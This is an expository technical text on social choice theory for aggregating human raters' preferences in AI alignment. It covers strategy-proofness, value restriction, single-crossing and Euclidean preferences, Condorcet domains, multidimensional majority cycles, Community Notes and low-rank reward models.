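Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, also assume that preferences are weighted sums of features, but they do not address how to estimate them. When the system must choose between two responses, their method counts only which one each rater prefers. A rule is then strategy-proof if extra support never hurts a response and the rule follows the raters when they all agree. Raters cannot gain by exaggerating because the rule ignores how strongly they feel. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does not apply, since each vote has only two options.

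One such rule picks a rater at random for each pair and follows that rater's preference. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can match this lottery's average effect on every rater to any desired accuracy. But because the lottery ignores how strongly raters feel, it can deliver an arbitrarily small fraction of the best total welfare when a few raters care a great deal and most others lean slightly the other way. In their four datasets of real choices, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses, the lottery lost only a limited share of the best total. However, in the language model data, which had 2,387 raters, it left some people worse off than a system choosing at random.

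They also find a case in which ordinary RLHF is itself strategy-proof, which seems to contradict Kleine Buening and colleagues. In this case, raters always choose the response they prefer, and the system gets the same mix of questions in use as in training. The trained model then has, on average, the same effect as following a randomly chosen rater. If raters' choices are noisy, raters can again gain by exaggerating. A rater who would honestly choose a over b 73% of the time can make the model favour a more by choosing it every time. The result also doesn't apply if the developer then tunes the model to give the highest-scoring response every time. The methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues showed to be manipulable, by contrast, use strength of preference and pick whatever behaviour maximizes a total or a minimum across raters.

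### Do paid raters have a reason to misreport?

A paid rater who will never use the system, and whose pay doesn't depend on the answers, has little to gain from the lies described above. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that raters might misreport to promote narratives they favour, though they did not observe this. To have this motive, a rater must care how the system treats other people. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* calls such preferences "nosy" and gives the example of not wanting others to see instructions for building a bomb. The rater must also expect their answers to make a difference, which is more plausible when few people rate a topic. Finally, they must have some idea of how the developer combines the answers. Conitzer and colleagues warn against relying on raters' ignorance of the aggregation rule, which they compare to relying on obscurity for computer security.

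Raters have a different motive to misreport when their pay depends on agreement. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), when OpenAI hired raters for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, it selected candidates partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, and tended to reject those who agreed less than 75% of the time. A candidate who wants the job has an incentive to report what the researchers would prefer. That suits a developer who wants raters to apply its standards, as OpenAI said it did, but it distorts the data for a developer who wants to know what the raters themselves think. Taking the median cannot correct this, because the reward depends on the rater's report and not on the final outcome.

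Payments can also encourage honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to peer-prediction schemes, which are meant to elicit truthful opinions when nobody can check the answers against a known truth. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payment rules are often impractical, so their algorithm doesn't use them.

A strategy-proof rule removes the incentive to misreport a preference, but some raters may have no preference to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer without holding an opinion, or make one up on the spot. Across two RLHF datasets, they found that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

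## Which other patterns of preference guarantee a coherent result?

Single-peaked preferences cannot produce a cycle because every set of three responses includes one that no rater ranks last of the three. Other patterns also exclude cycles. Some depend on ordering the raters, rather than the responses, along a line, and others need no line. Their guarantees differ, and one pattern that closely resembles single-peakedness does not guarantee a coherent result. Ties complicate matters as before, so the results assume an odd number of raters, each with a strict ranking.

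### Value restriction

In 1966 the economist Amartya Sen generalized the never-last property to a condition called value restriction. A profile is value-restricted if every set of three responses contains one that no rater ranks best of the three, one that no rater ranks in the middle, or one that no rater ranks worst. Different sets of three may meet the condition in different ways.

Suppose three raters compare a full answer (a), a half-answer (b) and a refusal (c) to the question about combining two medicines. Their rankings are a, b, c; a, c, b; and c, b, a. Each response comes last for someone, so the profile is not single-peaked on any axis. But nobody ranks the half-answer first, so the profile is value-restricted, and the majority order is a, c, b.

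By the earlier overlap argument, a majority cycle requires Condorcet's three rankings, in which each response comes first once, second once and last once. A value-restricted profile cannot contain all three.

The converse also holds, so a profile is value-restricted exactly when it lacks Condorcet's pattern. The six rankings of three responses form two circles, one consisting of abc, bca and cab, and the other of acb, cba and bac. A profile without Condorcet's pattern is missing at least one ranking from each circle. Suppose abc is missing. If acb is also missing, nobody ranks a first. If cba is also missing, nobody ranks b second, and if bac is also missing, nobody ranks c last. The same reasoning applies whichever ranking is missing from the first circle. A value-restricted profile therefore contains at most four of the six rankings of any trio.

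Every single-peaked profile is value-restricted, but raters may lack a common axis even if every trio contains a response that none of them ranks last. Elkind and colleagues give the example of two raters who rank four responses a, b, c, d and d, b, c, a. With only two raters, at most two responses in any trio can be ranked last, so at least one never is. But a and d must be at the ends of any common axis because each is ranked last overall by one rater. The first ranking then requires b to be next to a, while the second requires b to be next to d, and b cannot be next to both.

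### Limits on a ranking and limits on a profile

A developer could restrict preferences in two ways. The first is to list the rankings that each rater may hold, regardless of what the others hold. Single-peakedness on a fixed axis is a restriction of this kind, because anyone who knows the axis can check each rater separately. The second is to limit which rankings may occur together. Value restriction and single-peakedness on some shared axis both work this way. For example, Condorcet's three rankings violate these conditions only when all three occur together.

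Value restriction is sufficient for coherence, and whether it is also necessary depends on this distinction. For a particular profile, it is not necessary. Suppose three raters rank the responses c, a, b, one ranks them a, b, c and another b, c, a. All of Condorcet's rankings are present, but the three raters who agree outvote the others, so the majority order is c, a, b. If one of those three switches to a, b, c, the same rankings produce a cycle, with a beating b by 4 to 1, b beating c by 3 to 2 and c beating a by 3 to 2.

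A list of permitted rankings must satisfy value restriction to guarantee a transitive majority relation. If the list contains Condorcet's pattern on any trio, raters could choose rankings from it in proportions that produce a cycle. Elkind and colleagues show that this can happen with any odd number of raters from three upwards. They credit Sen and Prasanta Pattanaik (1969) with showing that value restriction is in this sense the widest condition that guarantees transitivity. Puppe and Slinko (2025), in *Condorcet Domains*, trace the characterization to Benjamin Ward in 1965, Sen in 1966 and Ken-ichi Inada in 1969.

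A developer who has every rater's complete ranking can count the votes to see whether the result is coherent. The conditions matter when the developer wants to know this in advance, or wants the result to stay coherent even if the number of raters holding each view changes.

The necessity result also assumes that raters never call two responses equally good. Suppose instead that each rater gives every response only a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and a beats b when more raters prefer a to b than b to a. Raters who give both responses the same mark do not affect the comparison, so a beats b exactly when a has more thumbs up. The majority relation therefore cannot cycle, whichever responses the raters approve. Sen and Pattanaik covered such cases with a further condition, extremal restriction, which constrains a trio only if some rater ranks all three responses without ties.

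### Single-crossing preferences

A profile is single-crossing if we can line up the raters so that, for every pair of responses a and b, everyone who prefers a to b stands on one side of everyone who prefers b to a. The place in the line where preference switches may differ from pair to pair.

Voters' preferences over income tax rates are a standard example of single-crossing preferences in economics. If one voter prefers a higher rate to a lower one, voters with lower incomes plausibly do too, because they gain more from redistribution. Raters of a language model might be ordered by expertise in the same way. Their preferences would be single-crossing if, whenever a rater preferred the more technical of two answers, every more expert rater did too.

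A small example has three raters in this order:

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | a | c | c |
| Middle | b | a | b |
| Worst | c | b | a |

The preference between a and b switches after rater 2, and the preferences on the other two pairs both switch after rater 1. The majority order is c, a, b, which is the same as rater 2's ranking.

With an odd number of raters, the majority relation always equals the median rater's ranking. Suppose the median rater prefers a to b. The raters at the two ends of the line cannot both prefer b to a, because preference would then switch twice along the line. So at least one of them agrees with the median rater, as does everyone between that rater and the median. Together with the median rater, they form a majority. The same argument works for every pair, so the majority relation is transitive because the median rater's ranking is.

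Single-peakedness alone does not guarantee such a representative rater. The five raters who ranked answers of different lengths have preferences that are both single-peaked and single-crossing, which explains why their majority order matched rater 3's ranking. Puppe and Slinko (2018), in *Condorcet Domains, Median Graphs and the Single-Crossing Property*, show that if every odd-sized group of raters with rankings from a given list has a representative rater, the list is either single-crossing or belongs to one exceptional type with exactly four rankings.

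Neither condition implies the other. The three-rater example above is single-crossing but not single-peaked, since each response comes last for someone. Conversely, suppose four raters rank the responses a, b, c, d; a, b, d, c; b, a, c, d; and b, a, d, c. All four rankings are single-peaked on the axis c, b, a, d. But the first two raters disagree with the last two about a and b, while the first and third disagree with the second and fourth about c and d. The rankings are not single-crossing, because no ordering of the raters keeps the opposing sides apart on both pairs.

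If every response is some rater's favourite, a single-crossing profile is also single-peaked. The ranking of the rater at one end of the line of raters then serves as the axis.

Single-crossing also permits fewer different rankings. Each time the ranking changes from one rater in the line to the next, at least one pair of responses switches order, and each pair can switch only once. With m responses there are m(m−1)/2 pairs, so the profile contains at most m(m−1)/2 + 1 different rankings. For five responses the limit is 11, compared with 16 for single-peaked preferences.

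### One-dimensional Euclidean preferences

Single-peakedness relies on an ordering of the responses, and single-crossing on one of the raters. Euclidean preferences on a line give both responses and raters positions, and each rater prefers the nearer of any two responses. The five length-ordered answers fit this model with A to E at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the raters at 0, 0.75, 2.25, 2.75 and 4. Rater 3, at 2.25, is closest to C, then D, B, E and A, which matches the ranking that rater reported.

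Any profile of this kind is single-peaked along the axis given by the responses' positions. It is also single-crossing, because for any two responses, every rater to the left of their midpoint prefers the left one and every rater to the right prefers the right one, so preference switches only once along the axis. As with other single-crossing preferences, the majority relation is therefore guaranteed to be transitive and to match the median rater's ranking.

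The converse fails, because distances impose constraints that the two orders do not. Chen, Pruhs and Woeginger (2015), in *The one-dimensional Euclidean domain*, give a counterexample with three raters and six responses, here called A to F from left to right:

| Rater | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | C, B, A, D, E, F |
| 2 | C, D, B, E, F, A |
| 3 | E, D, C, F, B, A |

This profile is single-peaked on the axis A to F and single-crossing in the order shown. Now suppose the six responses had positions on a number line, and let each letter stand for its position. Rater 1 prefers C to B and so stands to the right of their midpoint, but prefers A to D and so stands to the left of theirs. The other raters' rankings yield similar constraints:

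- From rater 1, B + C < A + D.
- From rater 2, who prefers F to A and B to E, A + F < B + E.
- From rater 3, who prefers E to D and C to F, D + E < C + F.

Adding the three inequalities puts the sum of all six positions on both sides, so the sum would have to be less than itself.

Chen and colleagues also prove that no finite list of forbidden patterns identifies Euclidean profiles, whereas such lists exist for single-peaked and single-crossing profiles. A developer who cares only about coherence doesn't need the stronger Euclidean condition, but it matters to someone who wants to measure how far apart raters and responses are.

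### Group-separable preferences

In the 1960s, Inada introduced a condition based on categories instead of a line. A profile is group-separable if every set of two or more responses can be split into two groups so that each rater ranks everything in one group above everything in the other. Raters may disagree about which group is better.

Suppose a developer has a short answer (s), a long answer (l), a curt refusal (c) and a polite refusal (p). Three raters rank them:

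| Rater | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | s, l, c, p |
| 2 | l, s, p, c |
| 3 | p, c, s, l |

Every rater ranks both answers above both refusals, or both below, so the majority relation follows from votes between groups. Answers beat refusals, the short answer (s) beats the long one (l), and the polite refusal (p) beats the curt one (c), each by 2 to 1. The majority order is therefore s, l, p, c, which no rater holds. In general, the winning group takes the higher places and the same procedure orders the responses within each group, so no cycle can form.

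Group-separable profiles meet value restriction because any three responses split into a pair and a single response that no rater ranks between the other two. The example is not single-peaked, because three different responses are ranked last. It is not single-crossing either, because each rater disagrees with both of the others on some pair, so no ordering of the raters works, whichever one is in the middle.

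This pattern is plausible when raters first decide between kinds of response and then compare responses of the same kind. It fails if some raters compare across kinds. For instance, some might rank a polite refusal between a good answer and a poor one, while others rank an answer between two refusals.

### Trees and circles

Gabrielle Demange generalized the axis to a tree in 1982. A tree links the responses so that exactly one path connects any two, and an ordinary axis is a tree without branches. A ranking is single-peaked on the tree if the rater likes responses less the further they are along any path from the rater's favourite.

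Suppose x is a plain answer, and a, b and c are versions of it that add an example, a warning and a list of sources, respectively. The tree links x to each of the other three. A rater whose favourite is a, b or c must rank x second, because x lies on the path to the other two, which can come in either order. A rater who likes x best can rank the other three in any order. Together, these cases allow 12 of the 24 possible rankings, compared with 8 on a line.

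Preferences that are single-peaked on a tree guarantee a Condorcet winner but not a transitive majority relation. If three raters all put x first and order a, b and c as in Condorcet's paradox, x wins but a, b and c form a majority cycle.

The winner always exists. To find it, we can start at any response and keep moving to a neighbour on the tree that beats the current one. This walk cannot turn back, because only one of two linked responses wins their contest, and it cannot loop, because a tree has no loops. It must therefore stop at a response w that beats all its neighbours. Any response d further away lies beyond one of those neighbours, say y. Every rater who prefers w to y also prefers w to d, since otherwise the rater's preferences would have a valley at y. The majority that prefers w to y therefore also prefers w to d.

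Demange proved that no tree with branches guarantees transitivity. Removing an option can also end a tree's guarantee of a winner, which cannot happen on a line. If the developer withdraws x from the example, perhaps because the plain answer contains an error, the remaining options form a cycle and none of them wins.

Arranging the raters on a tree preserves more of the guarantee than arranging the responses on one. The condition is that, for each pair of responses, preference switches across at most one link of the tree. Elkind and colleagues report that, with an odd number of raters, the majority relation is then still transitive and matches some rater's ranking.

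Joining the two ends of an axis into a circle removes the guarantee of a coherent result. Peters and Lackner (2020), in *Preferences Single-Peaked on a Circle*, call a profile single-peaked on a circle if, for each rater, the circle can be cut at some point so that the rater's preferences are single-peaked on the resulting line. The cutting point may differ between raters. Times of day form such a circle. The definition also covers a mixture of raters who want a moderate response and raters who prefer either extreme, because a ranking that is lowest in the middle of the axis has a single peak once the ends are joined.

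With three responses, every ranking is single-peaked on a circle, including all of Condorcet's. Majority cycles can also occur with more responses. In the earlier example of five answers, all five raters' rankings are single-peaked on the circle formed by joining A to E, including Rater 3's unusual ranking, E, A, D, B, C, which produced a majority cycle. Peters and Lackner prove that any combination of majority results can arise from rankings that are single-peaked on a circle. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem also applies in full to such rankings. Agreement on how the responses are arranged therefore guarantees a coherent result only if the arrangement has the right shape.

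### How the conditions compare

Four responses can be ranked in 24 ways. The last column gives the largest number of these rankings that a profile can contain and still meet the condition.

| Condition | Guarantee with an odd number of raters | Relation to other conditions | Rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean on a line | Transitive, matches the median rater | Implies single-peaked and single-crossing | 7 |
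| Single-crossing | Transitive, matches the median rater | Implies value-restricted | 7 |
| Single-peaked on a line | Transitive, median peak wins | Implies value-restricted, and single-peaked on a tree and on a circle | 8 |
| Group-separable | Transitive | Implies value-restricted | 8 |
| Value-restricted | Transitive | Includes all of the above | 9 |
| Single-peaked on a tree | Condorcet winner only | Includes single-peaked on a line | 12 |
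| Single-peaked on a circle | None | Includes single-peaked on a line | 16 |

### Condorcet domains

A set of rankings is a Condorcet domain if any odd number of raters who choose their rankings from it produce a transitive majority relation, even if some choose the same ranking. By the necessity result above, a set is a Condorcet domain if and only if it is value-restricted on every trio.

Larger domains give raters more freedom, so mathematicians have asked how large a domain can be and still guarantee a coherent result. The rankings that are single-peaked on a fixed axis form a domain of size 2^(m−1), where m is the number of responses. In the 1970s researchers found other domains of the same size, and Charles Johnson conjectured that none could be larger.

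The conjecture is false for four responses. These nine rankings form a Condorcet domain, one more than the conjecture allows:

abcd, acbd, cabd, acdb, cadb, cdab, cdba, dcab, dcba

Raters never rank response b best among a, b and c or among a, b and d, and they never rank c worst among a, c and d or among b, c and d. Mixing never-best and never-worst conditions allows the extra ranking, whereas single-peakedness uses only never-worst conditions.

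Accounts differ on who refuted Johnson's conjecture. Puppe and Slinko's book credits Ki Hang Kim and Fred Roush with finding a counterexample in 1980, a domain of nine rankings. *An orderly algorithm for generation of Condorcet Domains* (Zhou and Markström, 2025) credits James Abello and Johnson himself with refuting it six years after Johnson proposed it. In 1992 John Craven, unaware of the earlier work, proposed the same conjecture. This prompted Peter Fishburn to find a new counterexample with five responses and then a general method for building large domains.

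| Responses | Single-peaked on a fixed axis | Largest Condorcet domain | All rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 | 24 |
| 5 | 16 | 20 | 120 |
| 6 | 32 | 45 | 720 |
| 7 | 64 | 100 | 5,040 |
| 8 | 128 | 224 | 40,320 |

Nobody knows the exact maximum beyond eight responses. Karpov, Markström and colleagues (2026), in *Improved lower bounds for the maximum size of Condorcet domains*, used a supercomputer to search for larger domains. They had noticed that the largest known domains tend to contain two large, matching domains with one fewer response. Their program therefore joined pairs of large domains that agreed on the responses they shared, then searched for conditions on the remaining trios. This produced the largest known domains for 9 to 20 responses, and an existing construction extended the records to 25.

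They used these domains to prove that the maximum size grows at least as fast as a constant times 2.198139^m, a slight improvement on the previous bound of 2.1973^m. Either bound means that the largest domains outgrow the single-peaked one exponentially. Ran Raz had earlier proved an upper bound of c^m for some fixed number c.

The upper limit matters more to a developer who wants to give raters freedom without risking cycles. The number of possible rankings of m responses, m!, eventually outgrows c^m for any constant c, so the share that a Condorcet domain can include shrinks towards zero as m grows. With eight responses, the largest domain contains about 0.6% of the rankings.

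The largest domains also lack the simple interpretation that raters judge responses along a common line. Two raters with single-peaked preferences can rank the responses in exactly opposite orders, but the record domain for eight responses contains no such pair of rankings. Clemens Puppe proved in 2018 that the single-peaked domain is the only maximal Condorcet domain with three properties: every response can be someone's favourite, two of the rankings are exact opposites, and raters can move between any two permitted rankings by swapping neighbouring responses while staying in the domain.

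### Yes-or-no judgments on linked questions

Raters often answer questions instead of ranking responses. Suppose a rule forbids medical advice without an adequate warning. Three raters agree that a response breaks the rule exactly when it gives medical advice and lacks an adequate warning, but they disagree about the response:

| | Gives medical advice? | Lacks an adequate warning? | Breaks the rule? |
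|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each rater's answers are consistent with the rule, but the majority's three answers contradict it. A developer will therefore record a violation if they ask only the two factual questions and deduce the verdict, but not if they ask only for the verdict.

Christian List (2003), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, showed that majority judgments are consistent under a condition he called unidimensional alignment. It holds if the raters can be lined up so that, on every question, all those who answer yes are on one side of all those who answer no. The side may differ between questions. This condition is the counterpart of single-crossing, and the same argument shows that the majority's answers match the median rater's,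 so they are consistent because that rater's answers are.

The example fails the condition because each rater is alone on one question, so none can be placed in the middle of the ordering. If rater 3 instead answered no to all three questions, the raters would line up from strictest to most lenient, and the majority would agree with rater 2 that the response gives medical advice, has an adequate warning and complies with the rule. Alignment is plausible if raters differ only in overall strictness, but less so if one rater is strict about what counts as advice and another about what counts as a warning.

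Franz Dietrich and List (2010), in *Majority Voting on Restricted Domains*, found weaker conditions, the most general of which extends value restriction. It applies to every set of answers that is inconsistent as a whole but becomes consistent if any one answer is dropped. Each such set must include two answers such that no rater gives both. Majorities then cannot support every answer in the set, because the majorities for those two answers would share at least one rater, who would have given both.

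In the medical example, the contradictory set is "gives advice", "lacks a warning" and "does not break the rule". Rater 1 accepts the first two, rater 2 the first and third, and rater 3 the last two, so the condition fails. Rankings fit the same scheme if we treat each comparison as a yes-or-no question. The judgments "a is better than b", "b is better than c" and "c is better than a" contradict one another, and a rater who accepts the first two ranks the responses a, b, c. Each pair of these judgments gives one of Condorcet's three rankings in this way, so requiring at least one pair that no rater accepts means requiring one of those rankings to be absent, which is value restriction again.

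## What happens when raters judge on more than one quality?

Raters can agree about every quality of the responses and still produce a majority cycle, because they may disagree about which quality matters most. Suppose three raters all accept these scores:

| | Helpfulness | Caution | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Rater 1 judges by helpfulness and ranks the responses A, C, B. Rater 2 judges by caution and ranks them B, A, C. Rater 3 judges by brevity and ranks them C, B, A. A majority prefers B to A, A to C, and C to B, each by 2 to 1.

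This can happen even if the raters consider all three qualities. Each response's scores add up to 6, so a rater who gives one quality more than a third of the weight and splits the rest equally between the other two ranks the responses as if only that first quality counted. A single AI judge would also produce the same cycle if it applied three principles and sided with whichever response won on two of them.

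Because the total is fixed, any two of a response's scores determine the third. The responses therefore vary along only two independent dimensions, which is enough for a cycle to occur.

### Majority rule in a plane

Economists and political scientists study this problem by extending Euclidean preferences from a line to a space with one dimension for each quality. Each rater still prefers whichever option is nearer to their ideal point. On a line, the median ideal point beats every other option in a majority vote, but in a plane there is usually no option that beats all the others.

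If three raters' ideal points form a triangle, any option that is not on the line through two of those points can be outvoted. Moving the option straight towards that line brings it closer to both points, so those two raters prefer the new option and outvote the third. No point is on all three lines through the triangle's sides, so every option can be beaten in this way.

In 1967 Charles Plott worked out when no majority can beat an option, assuming that raters' satisfaction varies smoothly across the space. Suppose the number of raters is odd and the option is the ideal point of exactly one of them. If raters judge by distance, the option is unbeaten exactly when the other raters can be paired so that the two ideal points in each pair lie in opposite directions from it. Moving a single ideal point slightly off its line breaks this condition, so real raters are very unlikely to meet it. In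 a plane, an unbeaten option can be easier to get with an even number of raters. If four ideal points are the corners of a quadrilateral, no majority can beat the point where the diagonals cross, because any move away from it takes at least one rater in each opposite pair further from their ideal.

Suppose raters judge by distance in two or more dimensions, and every option loses to some other option in a majority vote. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that a series of majority votes can then lead from any point in the space to any other. In the example below, the two dimensions are detail and warmth, measured from rater 1's ideal, and the three raters' ideal points are (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10). The table shows three successive votes in which the new option beats the previous one each time.

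| Option | Distance from rater 1 | Distance from rater 2 | Distance from rater 3 | Raters who voted for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 4.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 | Starting point |
| (3, −2) | 3.6 | 7.3 | 12.4 | 1 and 2 |
| (11, 6) | 12.5 | 6.1 | 11.7 | 2 and 3 |
| (−10, 6) | 11.7 | 20.9 | 10.8 | 1 and 3 |

After three votes, all three raters are further from the outcome than they were from the starting point. They would all prefer to go back, even though a majority supported the result of each vote.

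Norman Schofield extended the analysis in 1978 to other preferences that vary smoothly across the space, and gave conditions under which the route can consist of arbitrarily small steps. Jeffrey Banks later corrected errors in some of Schofield's proofs.

These theorems show that a route exists, but not that a group will follow it. Someone has to propose the right options in the right order, and every point in the space has to be available. A developer who compares ten fixed responses may find no cycle among them. The risk is greater if the developer repeatedly generates new variants and adopts each one that a majority prefers to the current response. Because the developer compares each variant only with the current response, they could end up with one that every rater likes less than the first and never find out.

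### Deciding each quality separately

One remedy is to vote on each quality separately. This works best if preferences are separable, meaning that a rater's ideal level of one quality doesn't depend on the levels of the others. If preferences are also single-peaked on each quality, each vote is along a single dimension, so the median ideal level wins and raters can't gain by misreporting theirs.

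Preferences over AI responses are often not separable. *Aggregation* gives the example of helpfulness and harmlessness, where a highly helpful response may necessarily carry some risk. A rater might also want much more detail in a response that includes a warning than in one that doesn't. That rater can't name an ideal amount of detail without knowing how the vote on warnings will go.

Even when preferences are separable, voting on each quality separately can produce an outcome that most raters like less than another option. In the detail and warmth example, the median is 0 for both qualities, so the outcome is rater 1's ideal, (0, 0), but raters 2 and 3 would both prefer (4, 4). The procedure gives a stable answer only because raters never vote on combinations.

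With three qualities, voting on each one separately can produce a response that every rater likes less than some alternative. Suppose rater 1's ideal is one unit of detail and no warmth or humour, rater 2's is one unit of warmth alone, and rater 3's is one unit of humour alone. Raters vote 2 to 1 against each quality, so the chosen response has none of the three. It is a distance of 1 from each rater's ideal, while a response with a third of a unit of each quality would be only about 0.82 away.

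The result also depends on how the developer defines the qualities. Suppose the raters with ideals (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10) vote on the total of detail and warmth, and then on how much detail should exceed warmth. Their ideal totals are 0, 10 and 10, with a median of 10, and their ideal differences are 0, 10 and −10, with a median of 0. The outcome is 5 units of each quality, although the same raters got (0, 0) when they voted on detail and warmth directly.

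### Requiring more than a bare majority

Another remedy is to require more than a simple majority for one response to beat another. In a cycle of three responses, a rater with a strict ranking can support at most two of the three comparisons. Average support across the comparisons therefore can't exceed two thirds, so requiring more than two thirds of the votes for each win prevents such cycles. By the same argument, requiring more than (m − 1)/m of the votes prevents cycles of m responses.

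In 1979 Joseph Greenberg found a bound that depends on the number of dimensions, d, instead of the number of responses. Suppose the options fill a closed, bounded region without dents or holes, preferences are continuous, and each rater likes a blend of two options at least as much as the worse of them. If replacing an option takes more than d/(d+1) of the votes, some option is always unbeaten. With any lower requirement, some groups of raters have no unbeaten option.

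Caplin and Nalebuff showed that a smaller majority is enough if the raters' ideal points are suitably spread. Suppose a very large group of raters judge by distance, and their ideal points are spread evenly over a region without dents or holes. Then no option can win more than 1 − (d/(d+1))^d of the votes against the average ideal point. The same approach covers ideal points that form one central cluster, as in a bell curve. The required share never exceeds 1 − 1/e, about 63.2%, however many dimensions there are, which is where their 64% rule comes from.

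| Dimensions | Greenberg's bound | Caplin and Nalebuff's bound, even spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 75% | 57.8% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 61.4% |

The 64% rule depends on raters not splitting into separate camps. The three raters in the opening cycle each care about a different quality and don't form a single cluster. The cycle's majorities are 66.7%, so it would still occur under a 64% rule.

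Higher thresholds also leave more pairs of responses unordered. If 60% of raters prefer a new response to the current one, a rule that requires 64% keeps the current one. That may be acceptable for amending a constitution, where the existing text has special status. Usually neither of two responses sampled from a language model has that status, and a reward model still has to score both.

### Why single-peakedness in several dimensions is too weak

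The natural way to extend single-peakedness to several dimensions is to place the responses on d axes and require a rater to prefer y to x whenever y lies between x and the rater's favourite on every axis.

This condition allows too many rankings because very few responses lie between two others on every axis. In the opening example, the order is B, C, A on helpfulness and C, A, B on caution. C is in the middle on helpfulness and A is in the middle on caution, so no response lies between the other two on both. The condition never applies, so all six rankings satisfy it, including the three that formed the cycle.

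Elkind and colleagues prove that every profile of up to 2^(2^(d−1)) responses is single-peaked in d dimensions, however the raters rank them. This covers up to 4 responses with two axes, 16 with three and 256 with four. Even a profile containing all 21 trillion possible rankings of 16 responses would be single-peaked in three dimensions. A developer therefore learns nothing about the raters by finding three axes that fit their rankings of 16 responses.

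Requiring raters to judge by distance in the same space is a stronger condition, but it doesn't prevent cycles either, as the triangle of ideal points shows.

### One factor rules out cycles, but two do not

Ratings can depend on more than one quality and still give a coherent majority. Suppose rater i gives response j the score

$$s_{ij} = a_i + b_j + p_i q_j$$

Here a is the rater's general generosity, b is the response's quality as everyone sees it, p is the rater's position on some spectrum and q is the response's slant along that spectrum. Rater i prefers response j to response k when

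$$(b_j - b_k) + p_i\,(q_j - q_k) > 0$$

The rater's generosity no longer appears. The left side is a straight-line function of p, so it changes sign at most once as we move along the spectrum of raters. If the two slants are equal, it never changes sign, and everyone agrees about the pair. Preferences are therefore single-crossing, so with an odd number of raters and no tied scores, the majority relation is transitive and matches the ranking of the rater with the median position.

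This result holds for any combination of quality and slant in the responses, as long as raters differ from one another only in p and a. Coherence depends on how many ways the raters differ, regardless of how many ways the responses differ.

With two factors, the score becomes a + b + p₁q₁ + p₂q₂, and cycles can occur. The opening example has this form, where q₁ is a response's helpfulness, q₂ is its caution, and the shared quality b is the same for all three responses. Rater 1 has the position (1, 0) and rater 2 has (0, 1). Brevity equals 6 minus the other two scores, so rater 3 has the position (−1, −1) and a generosity of 6.

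The derivation also assumes that the formula fits each rater exactly. In practice, a rater's errors and moods can reverse their preference between two close responses and break the single-crossing pattern. So when one factor explains most of the variation in ratings, cycles are less likely but still possible.

### Community Notes

Community Notes, the system that adds context to posts on the social network X, uses a model of this form. Contributors write notes and rate how helpful others' notes are. In the version that *Aggregation* describes, a rating is the sum of an overall average, a term for the rater, a term for the note, the product of the rater's and the note's factors, and random error. The factors represent ideological leaning and can have any number of dimensions. The argument above applies when they have one.

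The system selects a note if its own term, b, passes a threshold, rather than by majority vote. Suppose note X has b = 3 and no slant, while note Y has b = 2 and a slant of 2. Three raters with positions −1, 1 and 2, and a generosity of 0, each give X a 3 and give Y 0, 4 and 6 respectively. Y wins the majority vote by 2 to 1 and has the higher average, but X has the higher b. Selecting on b is meant to favour notes that people on both sides find helpful over notes that please the larger side.

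Ranking by b can never produce a cycle, because b is a single number. It gives the ranking of an imaginary rater at position 0, whereas majority voting gives the ranking of the median rater. If we measured positions from 1 instead of 0, every predicted rating would stay the same, but Y's b would rise from 2 to 4 and Y would rank above X. The ratings alone don't determine where zero should be, so the method of fitting the model has to.

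With two or more factors, b would still rank the notes even if the raters' majority preferences formed a cycle, so the ranking is not evidence that those preferences are consistent.

### How many dimensions do preferences over AI responses have?

Some recent reward models give each rater a position, so we can ask how many dimensions it takes to represent raters' preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* connects this work to the ideal-point models that political scientists and psychologists have long used. The two main designs are ideal-point models, in which a rater prefers the response closer to their own ideal, and low-rank models. In a low-rank model, each rater's reward is a weighted sum of a few base rewards that all raters share.

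The number of base rewards bears directly on coherence. If each rater's weights are non-negative and add up to one, two base rewards r₁ and r₂ combine as

$$w\,r_1 + (1-w)\,r_2 = r_2 + w\,(r_1 - r_2)$$

Two base rewards give the one-factor model again, with r₂ as the shared quality and r₁ − r₂ as the slant, so the majority can't cycle. With three base rewards the majority can cycle, for example when three raters each put all their weight on a different one of helpfulness, caution and brevity. If weights may be negative, two base rewards are enough for a cycle.

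*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) uses an ideal-point model in which each rater's ideal is a blend of K prototypes, so all raters have the same ideal when K = 1. On a dataset of human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, the model predicted 59.3% of choices correctly with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. Extra prototypes did help in a test that added colour filters to images and simulated two groups of users who liked different filters. Accuracy there was 95.2%, compared with 75.4% for a model with a single shared preference.

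Their explanation is that the developers of real datasets had given raters strict instructions, which removed most of the differences between them. In Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of preferences between generated images, users disagreed on only 701 of the 12,487 training pairs that more than one user had labelled. If that explanation is right, the finding that one prototype was enough reflects the instructions as much as the raters' own preferences.

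Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, reported much larger gains from a low-rank model on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated conversations with language models. Their model predicted 71.0% of choices, compared with 62.5% for a single reward model, although it had fewer than four training examples per person on average. They chose the number of base rewards by testing values from 2 to 50 on held-out data, so the gain alone doesn't show how many dimensions are needed to describe the raters' preferences.

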